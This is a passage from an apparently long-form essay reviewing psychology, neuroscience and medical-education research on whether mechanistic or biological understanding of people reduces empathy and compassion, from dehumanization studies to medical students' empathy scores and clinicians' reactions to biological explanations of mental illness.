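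Robbins and Jack supported the distinction with evidence from two disorders. Psychopaths seem to understand other people's thoughts without sharing their feelings, while autistic people seem to share feelings but have trouble understanding thoughts. The contrast may be too neat, because autistic people differ greatly from one another and some have trouble recognising basic emotions in faces. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery have argued that agency, as well as experience, counts towards moral standing. If they are right, someone who sees a man as unable to act for reasons may care less about him while accepting that he feels pain.

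Trying to predict what a robot will do can make people less inclined to see it as a mere mechanism. Adam Waytz and colleagues showed people videos of robots starting a task, such as clearing dishes from a table, and paid some of them to predict what the robot would do next. Those people credited the robots with more of a mind, including consciousness and emotions, than people who only watched. The people predicting had no engineering knowledge to use, though, so thinking about goals may have been their only method.

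Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, did have such knowledge when he played IBM's computer Deep Blue. He knew that it chose its openings from an archive of past tournament games, and he beat it in an earlier match by playing openings that rarely appeared there. In the first game of their 1997 match, Deep Blue made a bizarre, losing move because of a bug. According to an account that Theriault and Young repeat, Kasparov began to suspect that it was hiding its strength, and he later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose some of its moves. His knowledge of the machine had kept him from attributing intentions to it, and he started to do so when he could no longer explain its play.

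The Deep Blue story gives some support to the fear that complete knowledge would leave no room for seeing people as agents. It is weaker evidence about sympathy, since Deep Blue never looked as if it was in pain. Perceiving feelings seems to depend on a quicker process than working out a strategy does. In the 1940s, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of moving geometric shapes, which most viewers describe as a bully chasing two smaller victims. A patient known as SM, whose amygdala is damaged on both sides of her brain, described it mostly as shapes moving about. SM is only one patient, but her description fits Byrnes's suggestion that the amygdala helps link what people perceive to their social reactions.

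### Likening people to machines

Haslam argues in *Dehumanization* (2006) that "human" has two senses, so people can deny someone's humanity in two ways. Some traits, such as refinement, self-control and moral sensibility, are uniquely human. Others, such as warmth, emotion and curiosity, are central to human nature whether or not animals share them, as wings are central to being a bird although bats have them too. Denying people the uniquely human traits likens them to animals, as when propagandists call a minority vermin. Denying them human nature likens them to objects or automata, which Haslam calls mechanistic dehumanization.

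Earlier theorists mostly associated dehumanization with hatred and violence. Haslam thinks it also happens in everyday life, through ordinary ways of thinking about other people. He finds complaints about the mechanistic kind, which doesn't require disliking anyone, in writing about computers, standardised school tests, and hospitals that put measurements ahead of what patients feel.

Some psychologists doubt that dehumanization is anything more than strong dislike, and others, including the philosopher Ben Phillips, have tried to answer them. Vaes (2026) notes that people sometimes dehumanize those they like, such as sexualized women, and that dehumanization helps predict who will help and who will be violent even after accounting for dislike. Using brain imaging, Bruneau (2018) found that different regions tracked judgements of how human a group is and how likeable it is.

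This research gives good reason to think that concern for someone depends on how people perceive that person's mind. But a manager who treats his staff as interchangeable parts need not have any theory of how their brains work. To find out whether thinking about causes makes people perceive minds less, researchers have to get people to think about both causes and minds.

### Social and mechanical reasoning in the scanner

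In *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 45 students while they solved social and mechanical problems. Half the problems of each kind were short texts and half were videos. In one social text, a girl called Sue takes sweets from a jar, feels guilty and puts them back, and the students were asked whether her mother knows. In one mechanical text, a man on a moving snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes, and the students were asked whether the flare will land in front of him. They had 20 seconds to take in each problem and seven to answer. They also had rest periods, when they just looked at a cross.

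Jack and his colleagues studied two large brain networks. The default mode network is often active when people think about other people, and the task-positive network when they concentrate on a demanding problem. Social problems raised activity in parts of the default mode network above its resting level and pushed parts of the task-positive network below it. Mechanical problems did the opposite. Without the comparison with rest, the results might only have shown that each kind of problem uses some regions more than the other. The comparison also makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the pattern. The students found the mechanical problems harder, answering about 68 per cent correctly against 82 per cent of the social ones, but both kinds were harder than the resting condition, in which they stared at a cross.

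The researchers then examined brain scans of 396 other people at rest. In these people too, activity in one set of regions tended to fall as activity in the other rose, and the regions closely matched those from the experiment. Jack and his colleagues concluded that the opposition comes from how the brain works rather than from the particular tasks they used. They speculated that it helps people distinguish those they should feel for from objects they can use as they like.

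The suppression was clearest while the students were reading or watching. When they answered a social question, the task-positive network was no longer below its resting level. Jack and colleagues infer that people have trouble forming a social and a mechanical picture at the same time, but may be able to use both once they have them. Case Western Reserve University's announcement of the study made the stronger claim that people have a built-in limit on being empathetic and analytic at once.

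Other experiments also suggest that the opposition is not strict. *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex* (Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues, 2009) found that judging one's compatibility with another person and judging physical distances activated a common brain area. In *Cooperative and Competitive Contextual Effects on Social Cognitive and Empathic Neural Responses*, people who solved a spatial puzzle cooperatively showed more activity than people working alone, both in regions for thinking about minds and in regions for spatial reasoning, although the result fell just short of the usual significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

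Researchers also disagree about what some of the social regions do. *Rethinking the role of the rTPJ in attention and social cognition*, a follow-up from Jack's group, discusses a region on the right side of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. Some studies find that the same spot is active when people redirect their attention, and others find that the two activities use neighbouring spots. If it is the same spot, a drop in activity there does not necessarily mean that someone has stopped thinking about minds.

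For the question of care, however, the main weakness is that the students were explaining snowmobiles and a flare rather than people. Someone who forgot about the driver while following the flare's path had not begun to see him as a machine.

### The accountant and the heart

Jack, Dawson and Megan Norr came closer in *Seeing human* (2013), which reports two imaging studies based on Haslam's distinction. In the first, adults saw photographs while listening to short narrations that likened people to animals or machines, or contrasted them with either. Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers find way of thinking may enable battle but prevent war crimes* gives examples. A runner who drinks from a puddle on all fours is likened to an animal, an accountant who sees nobody and spends his day on spreadsheets is likened to a machine, and a basketball player who helps an opponent up after a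 hard game is contrasted with a machine.

Stories that likened people to machines lowered activity in the social network compared with humanizing stories. But activity in the analytic network generally stayed the same. It rose only for three relatively complex items, which were scientific descriptions of a working heart, brain patterns and a psychological phenomenon.

The participants were not doing any more mechanical reasoning, so it cannot have crowded out thoughts about the accountant's mind. It seems more likely that the narration gave them little to think about. Only the three scientific items resemble a neurologist's description of the woman at the kitchen table, and three items are too few to settle much. The participants also reported how each picture made them feel, which doesn't show whether they would have helped the accountant.

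The second study used pictures of humans, animals and machines without a story. Across both studies, only one region, in the middle of the parietal lobe, was consistently more active when people saw something as human. Jack and his co-authors suggest that the two networks play opposing roles in creating a sense of moral concern. That may be true, but the experiments measured the networks much more directly than they measured concern.

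### From seconds to years

A person who cannot think about neurons and feelings at the same time can still think about them in turn, which is all that Sellars and Dennett's view requires. According to Case Western Reserve University, the brain moves back and forth between the two networks even at rest. Jack wants surgeons to see a patient as a biological machine while cutting, then switch back to appreciate what the patient needs.

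A small prompt seems to be enough to change how people see someone. When psychologists showed people photographs of those they found disgusting, brain regions used for thinking about minds responded weakly. Activity in these regions rose when the viewers had to work out what the person in the photograph would prefer, a task that did not require them to give up any belief.

The timing can still matter. The husband would do his wife no harm if he thought about her hormones on the way to work instead of while she was complaining. Analytic thinking may also affect concern after it stops. Jack and colleagues cite an experiment by Deborah Small and others, in which people who had just done math problems gave less to charity in response to a picture and story of someone in distress. Such an effect would matter in a clinic where a doctor goes from a calculation to the next patient every ten minutes,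 even if it always wore off by the evening.

These experiments do not show that suppression lasting seconds can add up to a permanent loss. *Dehumanizing the Enemy* (French and Jack, 2015) discusses longer periods in war, citing the historian Christopher Browning's study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, whose members murdered Jewish civilians in occupied Poland. Most were not eager killers, but they became increasingly numb and pitied themselves for the unpleasant work more than they pitied their victims. Concern can evidently fade over months. But these men were under pressure from authority and their comrades, after years of propaganda against Jews, and had not come to see their victims differently by learning how human beings work.

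French and Jack think that soldiers should learn to set aside their moral responses for a time without losing them. They also describe how the American army changed its training after the Second World War, when a study claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of soldiers shot to kill. Instructors drilled recruits to fire at human-shaped targets and spoke of neutralizing targets instead of killing. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith writes that soldiers then fired far more often, but that psychological disorders from combat also rose. If so, many soldiers may have stopped feeling concern only while they fought, and felt it again afterwards. Critics have challenged the original study's methods, and combat can cause psychological disorders in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that concern can return.

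Jack goes further in the university's account, saying that only psychopaths can permanently avoid looking back on their actions with empathy. He and French also believe that troops recover more easily after treating the enemy as objects than after hating them as animals. These proposals about training are based on brain scans of civilians looking at photographs, and neither the scans nor Browning's history tested them.

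On Byrnes's hypothesis, the learned predictors keep learning throughout life, so a loss of concern might last when nothing corrects them. Suppose a clerk who decides benefit claims from forms alone comes, over the years, to feel nothing for the claimants. He never sees or hears anyone who could set off his inborn detectors, so the predictors stay uncorrected. A nurse who has learned to think of her patients as failing hearts still sees and hears them every day, and each meeting could bring the flag on again. On this reasoning, which goes beyond what Byrnes says, distance from people would do more lasting damage than knowledge of how they work. Doctors in training gain that knowledge while seeing more and more of their patients, although they also have strong reasons to protect themselves from what they see.

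## What medical training does to empathy

Doctors spend years learning to explain bodies by their parts, then apply that knowledge to thousands of patients. If mechanistic understanding erodes care, medical students should be among the first to care less. But a decline in their empathy could also come from what their teachers tell them about how much a doctor ought to feel. For much of the twentieth century, those teachers recommended keeping a distance.

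### Detached concern

William Osler, a physician who helped found the Johns Hopkins medical school, gave the best-known statement of this ideal in "Aequanimitas", an address to graduating students at the University of Pennsylvania in 1889. He recommended imperturbability, which he defined as "coolness and presence of mind under all circumstances", and a calm acceptance of whatever life brings. He warned that a doctor who looked flustered in an ordinary emergency would soon lose his patients' confidence, and he thought that calm judgement and delicate operations required a certain insensibility. According to *Does Osler's Aequanimitas Inform Our Contemporary Pursuit of Stillness?* (Young, 2022), the drug company Eli Lilly gave new medical graduates 150,000 copies of the book that opens with this address.

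Osler, whom critics accuse of telling doctors not to feel, told graduates to acquire "a judicious measure of obtuseness" (quoted in Coulehan, 1997) without hardening "the human heart by which we live". The physician and historian Charles Bryan thinks Osler meant the measured emotion of the later Stoics, not an absence of emotion. Bryan adds that Osler wanted doctors to control their faces to avoid frightening patients, who typically had serious illnesses that he could not treat effectively. None of these reasons for restraint depends on seeing the patient as a mechanism.

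The sociologist Renée Fox gave the ideal its modern name, detached concern, meaning that a doctor cares about a patient while keeping enough emotional distance to judge well. She had watched doctors at a Boston hospital try experimental treatments on patients close to death. Moses, Arnold-Forster and Schotland (2023) report in *Healthcare Practitioners' Emotions and the Politics of Well-Being in Twentieth Century Anglo-America* that she thought detachment served the research and protected the doctors. In "Training for 'Detached Concern'" (1963), Fox and the psychiatrist Harold Lief described how students acquire this stance in steps, from the anatomy laboratory to the wards. Students had to become detached from the sick body while staying attached to the patient, which at first struck them as contradictory. Lief and Fox thought that too much detachment could leave a student cynical or dejected.

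People still use the word "detachment" in both a good and a bad sense. *Exhausted through client interaction*, a study of people who work with clients, treats it as a way of regulating one's emotions in order to stay concerned, but notes that others understand it as disengagement, a way of not having to respond at all. A doctor who disengages has taken refuge in something like Strawson's objective attitude, whereas a doctor who regulates her feelings may be doing it for the patient's sake.

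### What a detached doctor may fail to learn

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist, argued in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* (2001) that detachment deprives doctors of knowledge as well as warmth. Doctors who defend detachment suppose they can work out what a patient feels while feeling nothing themselves. Halpern grants that anyone can usually see that a patient is sad, but says it is harder to find out what in particular is bothering him. She thinks patients tell this more readily to some doctors than to others.

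Halpern relies on studies of observed consultations, in which patients tended to hint at an emotional part of their history, often with a gesture, before talking about it. If the doctor asked a follow-up question but showed no response in their manner, the patients said no more. They gave fuller histories to doctors who did respond, and a doctor with a fuller history is more likely to reach the right diagnosis. Halpern also cites a meta-analysis which found that trust in the doctor was one of the best predictors of whether patients take their treatment as prescribed. Patients trusted doctors who seemed genuinely worried about them, but a friendly manner alone did not earn their trust.

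Her most troubling evidence is a case she took part in. Ms. G, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, had her second leg amputated and then learned that her husband was leaving her. She refused dialysis, knowing she would die without it. Within a day her doctors agreed that her future was hopeless. They increased her morphine, and she fell into a deep sleep and died. A week earlier they had written in her notes that she could expect a reasonable quality of life. She had felt just as hopeless after losing the first leg and had recovered, and her friends were keeping a daily vigil outside her door.

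Halpern thinks the problem was that the doctors did not know they were upset. They mistook their alarm for professional judgement, and nobody on the team talked about how the case was affecting them. A defender of Osler could argue that they felt too much, since they had caught Ms. G's despair and a cooler colleague might have reread the notes. Halpern wants doctors to cultivate "engaged curiosity", using their own emotional response as a prompt to ask what they are missing about the patient. Nobody can know whether Ms. G would have changed her mind, and Halpern is interpreting the case in hindsight. But the case shows why she thinks sharing a patient's feeling is not enough, and why a doctor who tries to have no feelings about a patient may still be acting on them.

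Osler and Halpern would agree that a doctor should not be ruled by her emotions, but they disagree about whether an unmoved doctor can find out what she needs to know. Knowing how kidneys work is not the problem on either view, and a doctor with the curiosity Halpern describes needs that knowledge as much as any other doctor.

### Whether students lose empathy

Most of the evidence on students comes from one questionnaire, the Jefferson Scale of Physician Empathy, which Mohammadreza Hojat and his colleagues devised at Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia. Students rate 20 statements from 1 to 7, so totals run from 20 to 140. The review *Is empathy an important attribute of midwives and other health professionals?* describes an early study in which 125 students' scores fell by an average of 2.5 points during their third year, their first with patients full time.

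In *The devil is in the third year*, Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009) then followed 456 students who entered the college in 2002 and 2004. The students filled in the scale on orientation day and at the end of each of their four years. Their scores did not change significantly during the first two years, had fallen by the end of the third, and had not recovered by graduation. The pattern was similar for men and women and across intended specialties. Only 121 students identified themselves on all five occasions and could be tracked individually. The other 335 showed a similar fall, which makes it less likely that the result came from who stayed in the study.

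Hojat's group later surveyed 10,751 students at 41 American schools of osteopathic medicine, which train fully licensed doctors. Physician's Weekly (2020) reports that they again found less empathy in later years of training, and that they added a questionnaire to detect students trying to make a good impression. But they surveyed all four years at once, and 3,616 first-year students took part compared with only 1,958 fourth-year students, so some of the difference between years may reflect who chose to respond.

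Jerry Colliver and colleagues had already objected to this kind of evidence in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2010). They argued that the declines were very small, that response rates were low and varied between surveys, and that nobody knew whether the scores reflected the care patients received. The early Jefferson result supports their point about size. A loss of 2.5 points over 20 statements is equivalent to each student moving one step down on two or three of them. A change that small can be statistically significant yet hard for any patient to notice.

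The balance of published findings has also shifted. In 2011 Melanie Neumann and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of medical students, 10 of which had found a decline in empathy. *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?* compares that tally with the one in Andersen and colleagues' 2020 review, *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy*. Of the 30 studies in the later review, 14 found a fall, four found a rise, six found no change, and six had ambiguous results, such as a rise on one scale and a fall on another. These tallies are only a rough guide, because they give a Portuguese study of 77 students the same weight as a Pakistani one of 1,453. Still, a decline found in fewer than half the studies in the later review is not a general rule of medical education.

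More recent research is just as mixed. Keshtkar, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, found that clinical students at Leicester scored 1.82 points lower than preclinical ones, again on a scale spanning 120 points. Students in the Greek study *The Greek Jefferson Scale of Empathy* scored about the same in their first, fourth and sixth years, with a slight rise in the fourth. At an American school where students see patients early and throughout the course, researchers tested 493 students from six successive classes at five points and report in *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* that scores at the end were either higher than at the start or no different. At the University of Navarra in Spain, teachers added four-hour workshops to each clinical rotation and asked students to write reflections afterwards. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez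 and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, found that scores there rose over six years.

Some of the favourable results come from teachers evaluating courses at their own schools, who have reason to welcome a rise in empathy. Schools also differ in whom they admit, and students weren't randomly assigned to them. But all these students had to learn anatomy, physiology and pathology. If that knowledge by itself reduced empathy, empathy should have held steady at few schools, but it did at quite a lot. Li, Liu and colleagues (April 2026) introduced *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among Chinese medical students*, a five-year study at Fudan University in Shanghai, by saying that it remains unclear how empathy changes during medical education.

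### What the questionnaires ask

Hojat defines empathy in patient care as mainly cognitive. According to Thomas Jefferson University's *Medical Students Become Less Empathic Toward Patients Throughout Medical School*, he means the ability to understand a patient's pain and perspective, the ability to communicate that understanding, and an intention to help. On the scale, students rate how far they agree with statements about, for example, the value of understanding patients' feelings, so it does not test whether they can understand them. Times Higher Education mentions that the scale also covers students' interest in non-medical literature. A student who has stopped reading novels because she works 70 hours a week would score a little lower, regardless of what she feels for her patients.

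A student's standards may change too. A new student who has hardly met any patients can sincerely say that she is good at seeing things as they do. Two years later, after sitting with a man who would not say why he was refusing treatment, she may give herself a lower score even though her understanding has improved, because she now knows how difficult it is.

Youssef, Nunes and colleagues (2014), in *An exploration of changes in cognitive and emotional empathy among medical students*, compared the Jefferson scale with two other measures among 669 students at a Caribbean medical school. One was the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how much they share others' feelings. The other was a test in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word for what the person is feeling. Scores on the Jefferson scale and the Toronto questionnaire were moderately correlated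 (0.48), and both were lower in later years. Scores on the eyes test had little connection with either, so students who described themselves as empathic were not noticeably better at recognising emotions. The eyes test is also limited, since someone might recognise emotions well without caring about others.

Different parts of empathy can also change separately. *Reliability of Greek version of the Toronto empathy questionnaire in medical students* cites a study by Quince and colleagues, which found that students' ability to understand other people's feelings did not change during their course. Women's tendency to share those feelings did not change either, and men's declined only slightly. The Greek study itself found a decline, and adds that empathy in general seems to fall less than empathy towards patients.

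If that is right, students are learning how a doctor behaves rather than becoming colder people. Halpern describes something similar in *New research links empathy to outcomes* (2013), an article in I.M. Matters, the American College of Physicians' newspaper. She says a doctor who is curious and concerned about people outside the hospital may come to work believing he is "supposed to be a scientist and detached". She says the nurses and social workers she works with are different because nobody trained them that way. Nurses also study physiology, so if her impression is accurate, the difference probably comes more from what doctors learn about their role than from what they learn about the body.

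### When the scores fall

In a traditional American medical school, students spend two years in lecture halls and laboratories and move to the wards in the third. If mechanistic knowledge caused the decline in empathy, the decline should come mostly in the first two years, when students acquire that knowledge fastest. Hojat and colleagues found no significant change in empathy during those years. According to the Greek Jefferson study, most reports of a decline place its start in the third or fourth year, when students move from preclinical to clinical training.

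One American study partly fits the other prediction. "Is There Hardening of the Heart During Medical School?", summarised in Bioethics Today's *One of medical school's lessons*, measured vicarious empathy, the tendency to feel what someone else is feeling. It fell significantly after the first and third years. Students learn a great deal of anatomy in the first year, so this result could support displacement. The researchers suggested that stress and anxiety caused the early fall. The timing does not show which explanation is right, because first-year students dissect bodies and worry about examinations in the same months.

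A defender of displacement can also reply to the Jefferson findings that mechanistic knowledge might do no harm until students apply it to particular people. In lectures, students learn about kidneys in general, and they begin to explain Mr Jones by his kidneys only when they reach the wards. This reply is reasonable and explains the third-year fall quite well, but it implies that students who meet patients from the beginning should lose empathy from the beginning. At the school with the integrated curriculum, students met patients early and finished with empathy scores at least as high as those they started with.

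Much else changes for students on the wards. Johanna Shapiro, who directed a medical humanities programme in California, told I.M. Matters that most students are very young and are suddenly facing death, suffering and conflict. Moses and colleagues quote a hospital chaplain, George Day, who wrote as early as 1968 that trainee doctors despaired of satisfying exacting chiefs and of giving patients the unhurried attention they had hoped to give. Neumann and colleagues concluded that clinical practice and the distress that went with it were the main reasons for the decline in empathy. Halpern cites research showing that students who became more distressed by patients' distress had a steeper fall in their ability to understand patients' feelings. This is consistent with people shutting out suffering they cannot relieve.

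Students also copy their seniors. *Making space for empathy*, a discussion of doctors' emotional work, cites an argument that teachers treat technical skill as fundamental and dealing with people as secondary. In *Between scientific capital and emotional capital*, a Swedish study from 2026, students said that doctors need some distance from patients' emotions to cope. One third-year student described temporarily disconnecting empathy as "a type of coping strategy that you learn as a doctor".

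If distress and role models are to blame, schools should be able to prevent the loss without teaching less biology. Robert Wood Johnson Medical School in New Jersey required students to take a humanism course throughout their clinical rotations. The students blogged about their experiences, talked through upsetting events together, and discussed fiction and films. According to *Humanism at heart*, the 209 students in two classes showed no significant fall on the Jefferson scale during the third year. The study had no comparison group at the same school, so the evidence that the course helped is only suggestive. But it does show that students can learn how diseases work, during the year that caused most concern elsewhere, without a significant fall in empathy.

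### The dissecting room

Dissection, one of C. S. Lewis's examples, is the most literal way to see a person as a set of parts. Students have never treated it as an ordinary lesson. According to American Medical News (2011), students around 1900 joked grimly to relieve the tension of work that the public still considered barely legal. By the middle of the century, teachers saw dissection as practice in detached concern. More recently, a teacher named Talarico decided that things had to change after a student said of a cadaver that she would "enable me to purchase a bunch of Mercedes". The remark is callous, but the student was thinking about income, not anatomy.

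The closest thing to a direct test is a 1994 study by Charlton and colleagues, whose abstract InterNICHE's *Studies Database* reproduces. Students answered questions about how they would react to scenarios involving death, then did so again after three months of dissection. Most of their reactions were weaker the second time, but they reacted more strongly when the person in the scenario was someone they knew. The researchers concluded that students quickly learn to think of dissection as quite separate from living people, and that they become less concerned about strangers who die and more concerned about people close to them.

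This is some of the best evidence that an early, mechanical part of medical training reduces care, and the effect appears before students face the burdens of working on the wards. But the pattern fits poorly with the view that anatomical knowledge is responsible. A student who cared less about people because she had seen how their bodies are put together should also care less about her father, whose body is put together the same way. It seems more likely that the students were protecting themselves from death in general and that dissection reminded them whom they could not bear to lose. Many were probably also living away from their families for the first time, which may have contributed. The abstract mentions no comparison group of new students who did not dissect, which would be needed to separate these causes.

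In an essay for The Hastings Center, a medical student describes being moved by holding a cadaver's hand. A few weeks later, a classmate remarked that the course could be dehumanizing, and the student realised that this once familiar feeling had become distant. The faculty had told the class in the first days that they would need to learn "appropriate detachment", so even here it is hard to tell whether the change came from dissection or from the advice.

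### Doctors watching needles

Questionnaires depend on what people say about themselves, so some researchers have looked for signs of empathy in the brain. In *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others* (2007), Yawei Cheng and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 doctors who practised acupuncture and 14 people with no such experience while they watched videos of needles going into parts of the body and of cotton buds touching the same places. In the people without experience, the needles activated regions that also respond to a person's own pain, such as the anterior insula. The doctors did not show this response, but they had more activity in regions associated with controlling emotion and with thinking about other minds. They also rated the needles as less painful.

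Jean Decety, Chia-Yan Yang and Cheng then used electrodes on the scalp, which track the timing of the brain's response much more precisely. They report in *Physicians Down-Regulate Their Pain Empathy Response* (2010) that the brains of people outside medicine responded differently to needles and cotton buds after about a tenth of a second, and again a little later. The doctors' recordings showed no difference at either point. The researchers proposed that doctors regulate their response very early, which keeps them from becoming upset and leaves them freer to help.

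The first experiment supports that interpretation better than the second. Activity in regions for controlling emotion suggests that the doctors were managing a reaction. In the second experiment the difference never appeared, even at a tenth of a second, which could equally mean that there was little reaction left to manage, as with anyone who has seen the same thing thousands of times. The acupuncturists also knew, unlike the other viewers, that acupuncture needles are very fine and often hurt little, so some of their calm may have come from a more accurate belief about what the patient was feeling. In that case, their knowledge made them less alarmed without making them care less.

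Whichever explanation is right, these experiments measured whether people share another person's pain, not whether they feel compassion. Someone who winces at every injection is not necessarily kinder than a nurse who has stopped wincing, and may be less helpful to a frightened child. Researchers cited in *Emotion Transfer, Emotion Regulation, and Empathy-Related Processes in Physician-Patient Interactions* argue that doctors could not carry out painful treatments without dampening their own response.

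The damping carries a risk, because a doctor who no longer feels anything at the sight of a needle may underestimate how much a procedure hurts and give too little pain relief. Halpern thinks that doctors should therefore deliberately try to understand what patients need during painful procedures, since they cannot count on feeling it. She also points out that a weaker response to needles does not show a weaker response to grief, and that many doctors visibly respond when a patient is afraid or bereaved. She cites evidence that doctors who can stay attuned to patients without becoming too anxious are the most satisfied with their work, even in palliative care, where most patients are dying. But doctors who found such work unbearable have probably left it, so this is weak evidence of how many people could learn to do the same.

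## Biological explanations of mental illness, empathy and stigma

Medical students learn physiology in the same years that they lose sleep, copy their seniors and watch patients die, so it is hard to tell which of these changes them. Psychologists who study attitudes to mental illness can better isolate the effect of an explanation. They can give two people the same description of a man who is terrified of strangers, tell one that his genes and brain chemistry caused his fear and the other that his childhood did, and compare how they feel about him.

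Many people have hoped that biogenetic explanations, which attribute mental illness to genes, brain chemistry or brain structure, would lead the public to blame patients less and empathise with them more. Matthew Lebowitz, who studied the question as a graduate student at Yale, told Yale Daily News that the evidence had not supported this. He explained the expectation by comparing mental illness with cancer and diabetes, which people don't blame anyone for having because the causes are biological.

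### How clinicians reacted

Lebowitz and Ahn (2014), in *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, report three experiments with American mental health clinicians, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. Each clinician read short descriptions of four invented patients. Each description gave symptoms but no diagnosis, and came with a passage about the causes.

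In the first study, 132 clinicians read about two patients with schizophrenia and two with social phobia, an intense fear of social situations. For each disorder, one patient came with a biological explanation and the other with a psychosocial one, based on events in the patient's life. For social phobia, the biological explanation included low serotonin, an overactive amygdala and heredity, and the psychosocial one included bullying, negligent parents and a failure to learn to trust other people. Lebowitz and Ahn varied which patient had which explanation, so that differences in how likeable the patients were would not favor either explanation. The second study had the same design, with 105 clinicians reading about major depression and obsessive–compulsive disorder.

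After each patient, the clinicians rated how well 18 adjectives described their feelings towards him or her, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The empathy score was the average rating of six adjectives: "sympathetic", "softhearted", "warm", "compassionate", "tender" and "moved". It measures compassion, since none of the six words describes sharing the patient's feelings. Six others, such as "upset" and "disturbed", measured the clinician's own distress.

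In both studies, the clinicians felt less compassion for patients whose symptoms had a biological explanation. If the type of explanation had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (F = 32.66 in the first study and 18.16 in the second).

The F values allow a rough estimate of how many clinicians reacted this way. The average gap in ratings between the two explanations was about half a standard deviation of the clinicians' individual gaps in the first study, and about four tenths in the second. If those gaps followed a bell curve, about seven in ten clinicians felt less for the patient with the biological explanation in the first study, and about two in three in the second. These figures indicate how consistent the reaction was, but not how far the ratings moved, since a drop of a fraction of a point on the seven-point scale would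 be enough to produce them if most clinicians shared it.

Medical doctors reported less compassion overall than the other clinicians, perhaps because of their training or the kind of person who chooses psychiatry. But the biological explanation lowered compassion ratings in both groups, so the reaction does not depend on medical training.

The third study was closer to ordinary practice, where explanations are rarely purely biological or purely psychosocial. Lebowitz and Ahn gave 106 clinicians cases of social phobia and depression, each with five causes. In the mainly biological version, four causes were biological, such as "abnormal brain activity", and one was psychosocial, such as "bereavement". The mainly psychosocial version reversed these proportions. Clinicians still felt less empathy for the patients with mainly biological causes (F = 9.43), although by the same rough estimate only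 about six in ten reacted this way.

The two explanations generally produced similar distress ratings, which counts against the possibility that the life stories were simply more upsetting to read. The exception was schizophrenia, where the biological explanation was more distressing.

The clinicians are unlikely to be a perfect sample, since they were volunteers recruited by postcard, and 13 to 17 per cent of the postcards delivered brought a response. They were also reacting to a few paragraphs on a screen about invented patients, and the small drop in empathy might not occur with a real patient after an hour in the same room.

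### Whether biology lowered compassion or life stories raised it

Lebowitz and Ahn point out a more important limit, which is that every patient came with an explanation, so the study doesn't show how the clinicians would have felt after reading about the symptoms alone. Reading about serotonin may have lowered their compassion, or it may have had no effect while reading about bullying raised it. Lebowitz also told PsychiatryOnline that the therapists may have kept a high level of empathy even for the patients with biological explanations.

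The experiments had no condition without an explanation, because clinicians in it would have read less about the patient, and any difference might then have come from the amount of information. That is a good reason to keep the comparison, but the experiments could also have included a group who read only the symptoms. Such a group would help distinguish between the rival views of mechanistic understanding. If a biological explanation lowers compassion below the level that symptoms alone arouse, the experiments support the view that mechanistic understanding displaces care. If it leaves compassion at that level, they fit the view that explanation and care coexist, and show only that a patient's life story raises compassion in a way that a biological explanation doesn't.

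Even when the amount of information was matched, the explanations also differed in how specific they were to the patient. The passage about serotonin could appear in millions of people's notes, whereas the bullying and the negligent parents belong to one man's life. Biological information can be just as specific. The report of the Paris patient, whose despair came and went with an electric current, is entirely about the effects of a physical cause, and few people could read it without feeling for her. Clinicians who read a report like that instead of a list of risk factors might have responded differently.

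Laypeople do not always react as these clinicians did. *The Depression Schema* describes experiments in which laypeople read about someone with symptoms of depression, and the researchers varied the label and the explanation of the symptoms. Emphasising the neurological basis of depression affected how well readers thought drugs would work, but in two of the experiments none of these changes affected empathy. The experiments could have missed a small effect, so they do not refute Lebowitz and Ahn, but they suggest that a sentence or two about the brain is not enough to reduce everyone's empathy.

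Even if biological information does no harm by itself, it could do harm by replacing information about a patient's life. Lebowitz and Ahn designed their comparison with a future in mind in which psychiatrists rely less on interviews about a patient's life and more on biological data. A psychiatrist who has ten minutes and spends them on a genetic report will not hear that her patient was bullied. On either interpretation of the results, the patient would lose the extra compassion that hearing about the bullying would have brought.

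### Less blame in court

The hope that biology would make people kinder was mainly a hope that they would blame others less, and it has some support. In an experiment published in 2012 by Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery, 181 American state trial judges sentenced a hypothetical offender whom an expert had diagnosed as a psychopath. Some of the judges also read testimony about a biological mechanism behind the condition. A judge might blame a man with an abnormal brain less, or might think he will always be dangerous and should stay in prison longer. On average, the judges who read the testimony gave sentences about a year shorter, just under 13 years compared with just under 14.

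Thirteen years is still a long sentence, and a judge can blame a man less without feeling any warmth towards him. In Strawson's terms, the testimony weakened a reactive attitude. The clinicians rated compassion, a different part of care, so the two results do not conflict.

Lebowitz and Ahn still wondered why less blame had not brought more compassion. They suggest that clinicians, unlike judges, don't see assigning blame as their job, and that the invented patients had symptoms but had done nothing wrong. Few therapists would blame a man for being terrified of strangers, so a biological explanation could do little to reduce blame. Blame may also have fallen while something else about the explanation outweighed the benefit, but Lebowitz and Ahn did not measure blame, so they could not tell. Tabery, who took no part in their research, told Lincoln Daily News that he hoped teachers would warn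 future clinicians about the effect so that they could resist it.

### The wider record on stigma

Researchers usually measure four components of stigma: blaming people for their condition, thinking them dangerous or unpredictable, wanting to keep a social distance from them (for example, not wanting one as a neighbour or colleague), and being pessimistic about their recovery. Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener (2013), in *The ‘side effects’ of medicalization*, combined the results of 28 experiments on how biogenetic explanations affect these reactions. They found that such explanations reduce blame, increase pessimism and usually don't change the desire for social distance. The explanations also made people with psychological problems seem more dangerous, but the researchers warned that this result could reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

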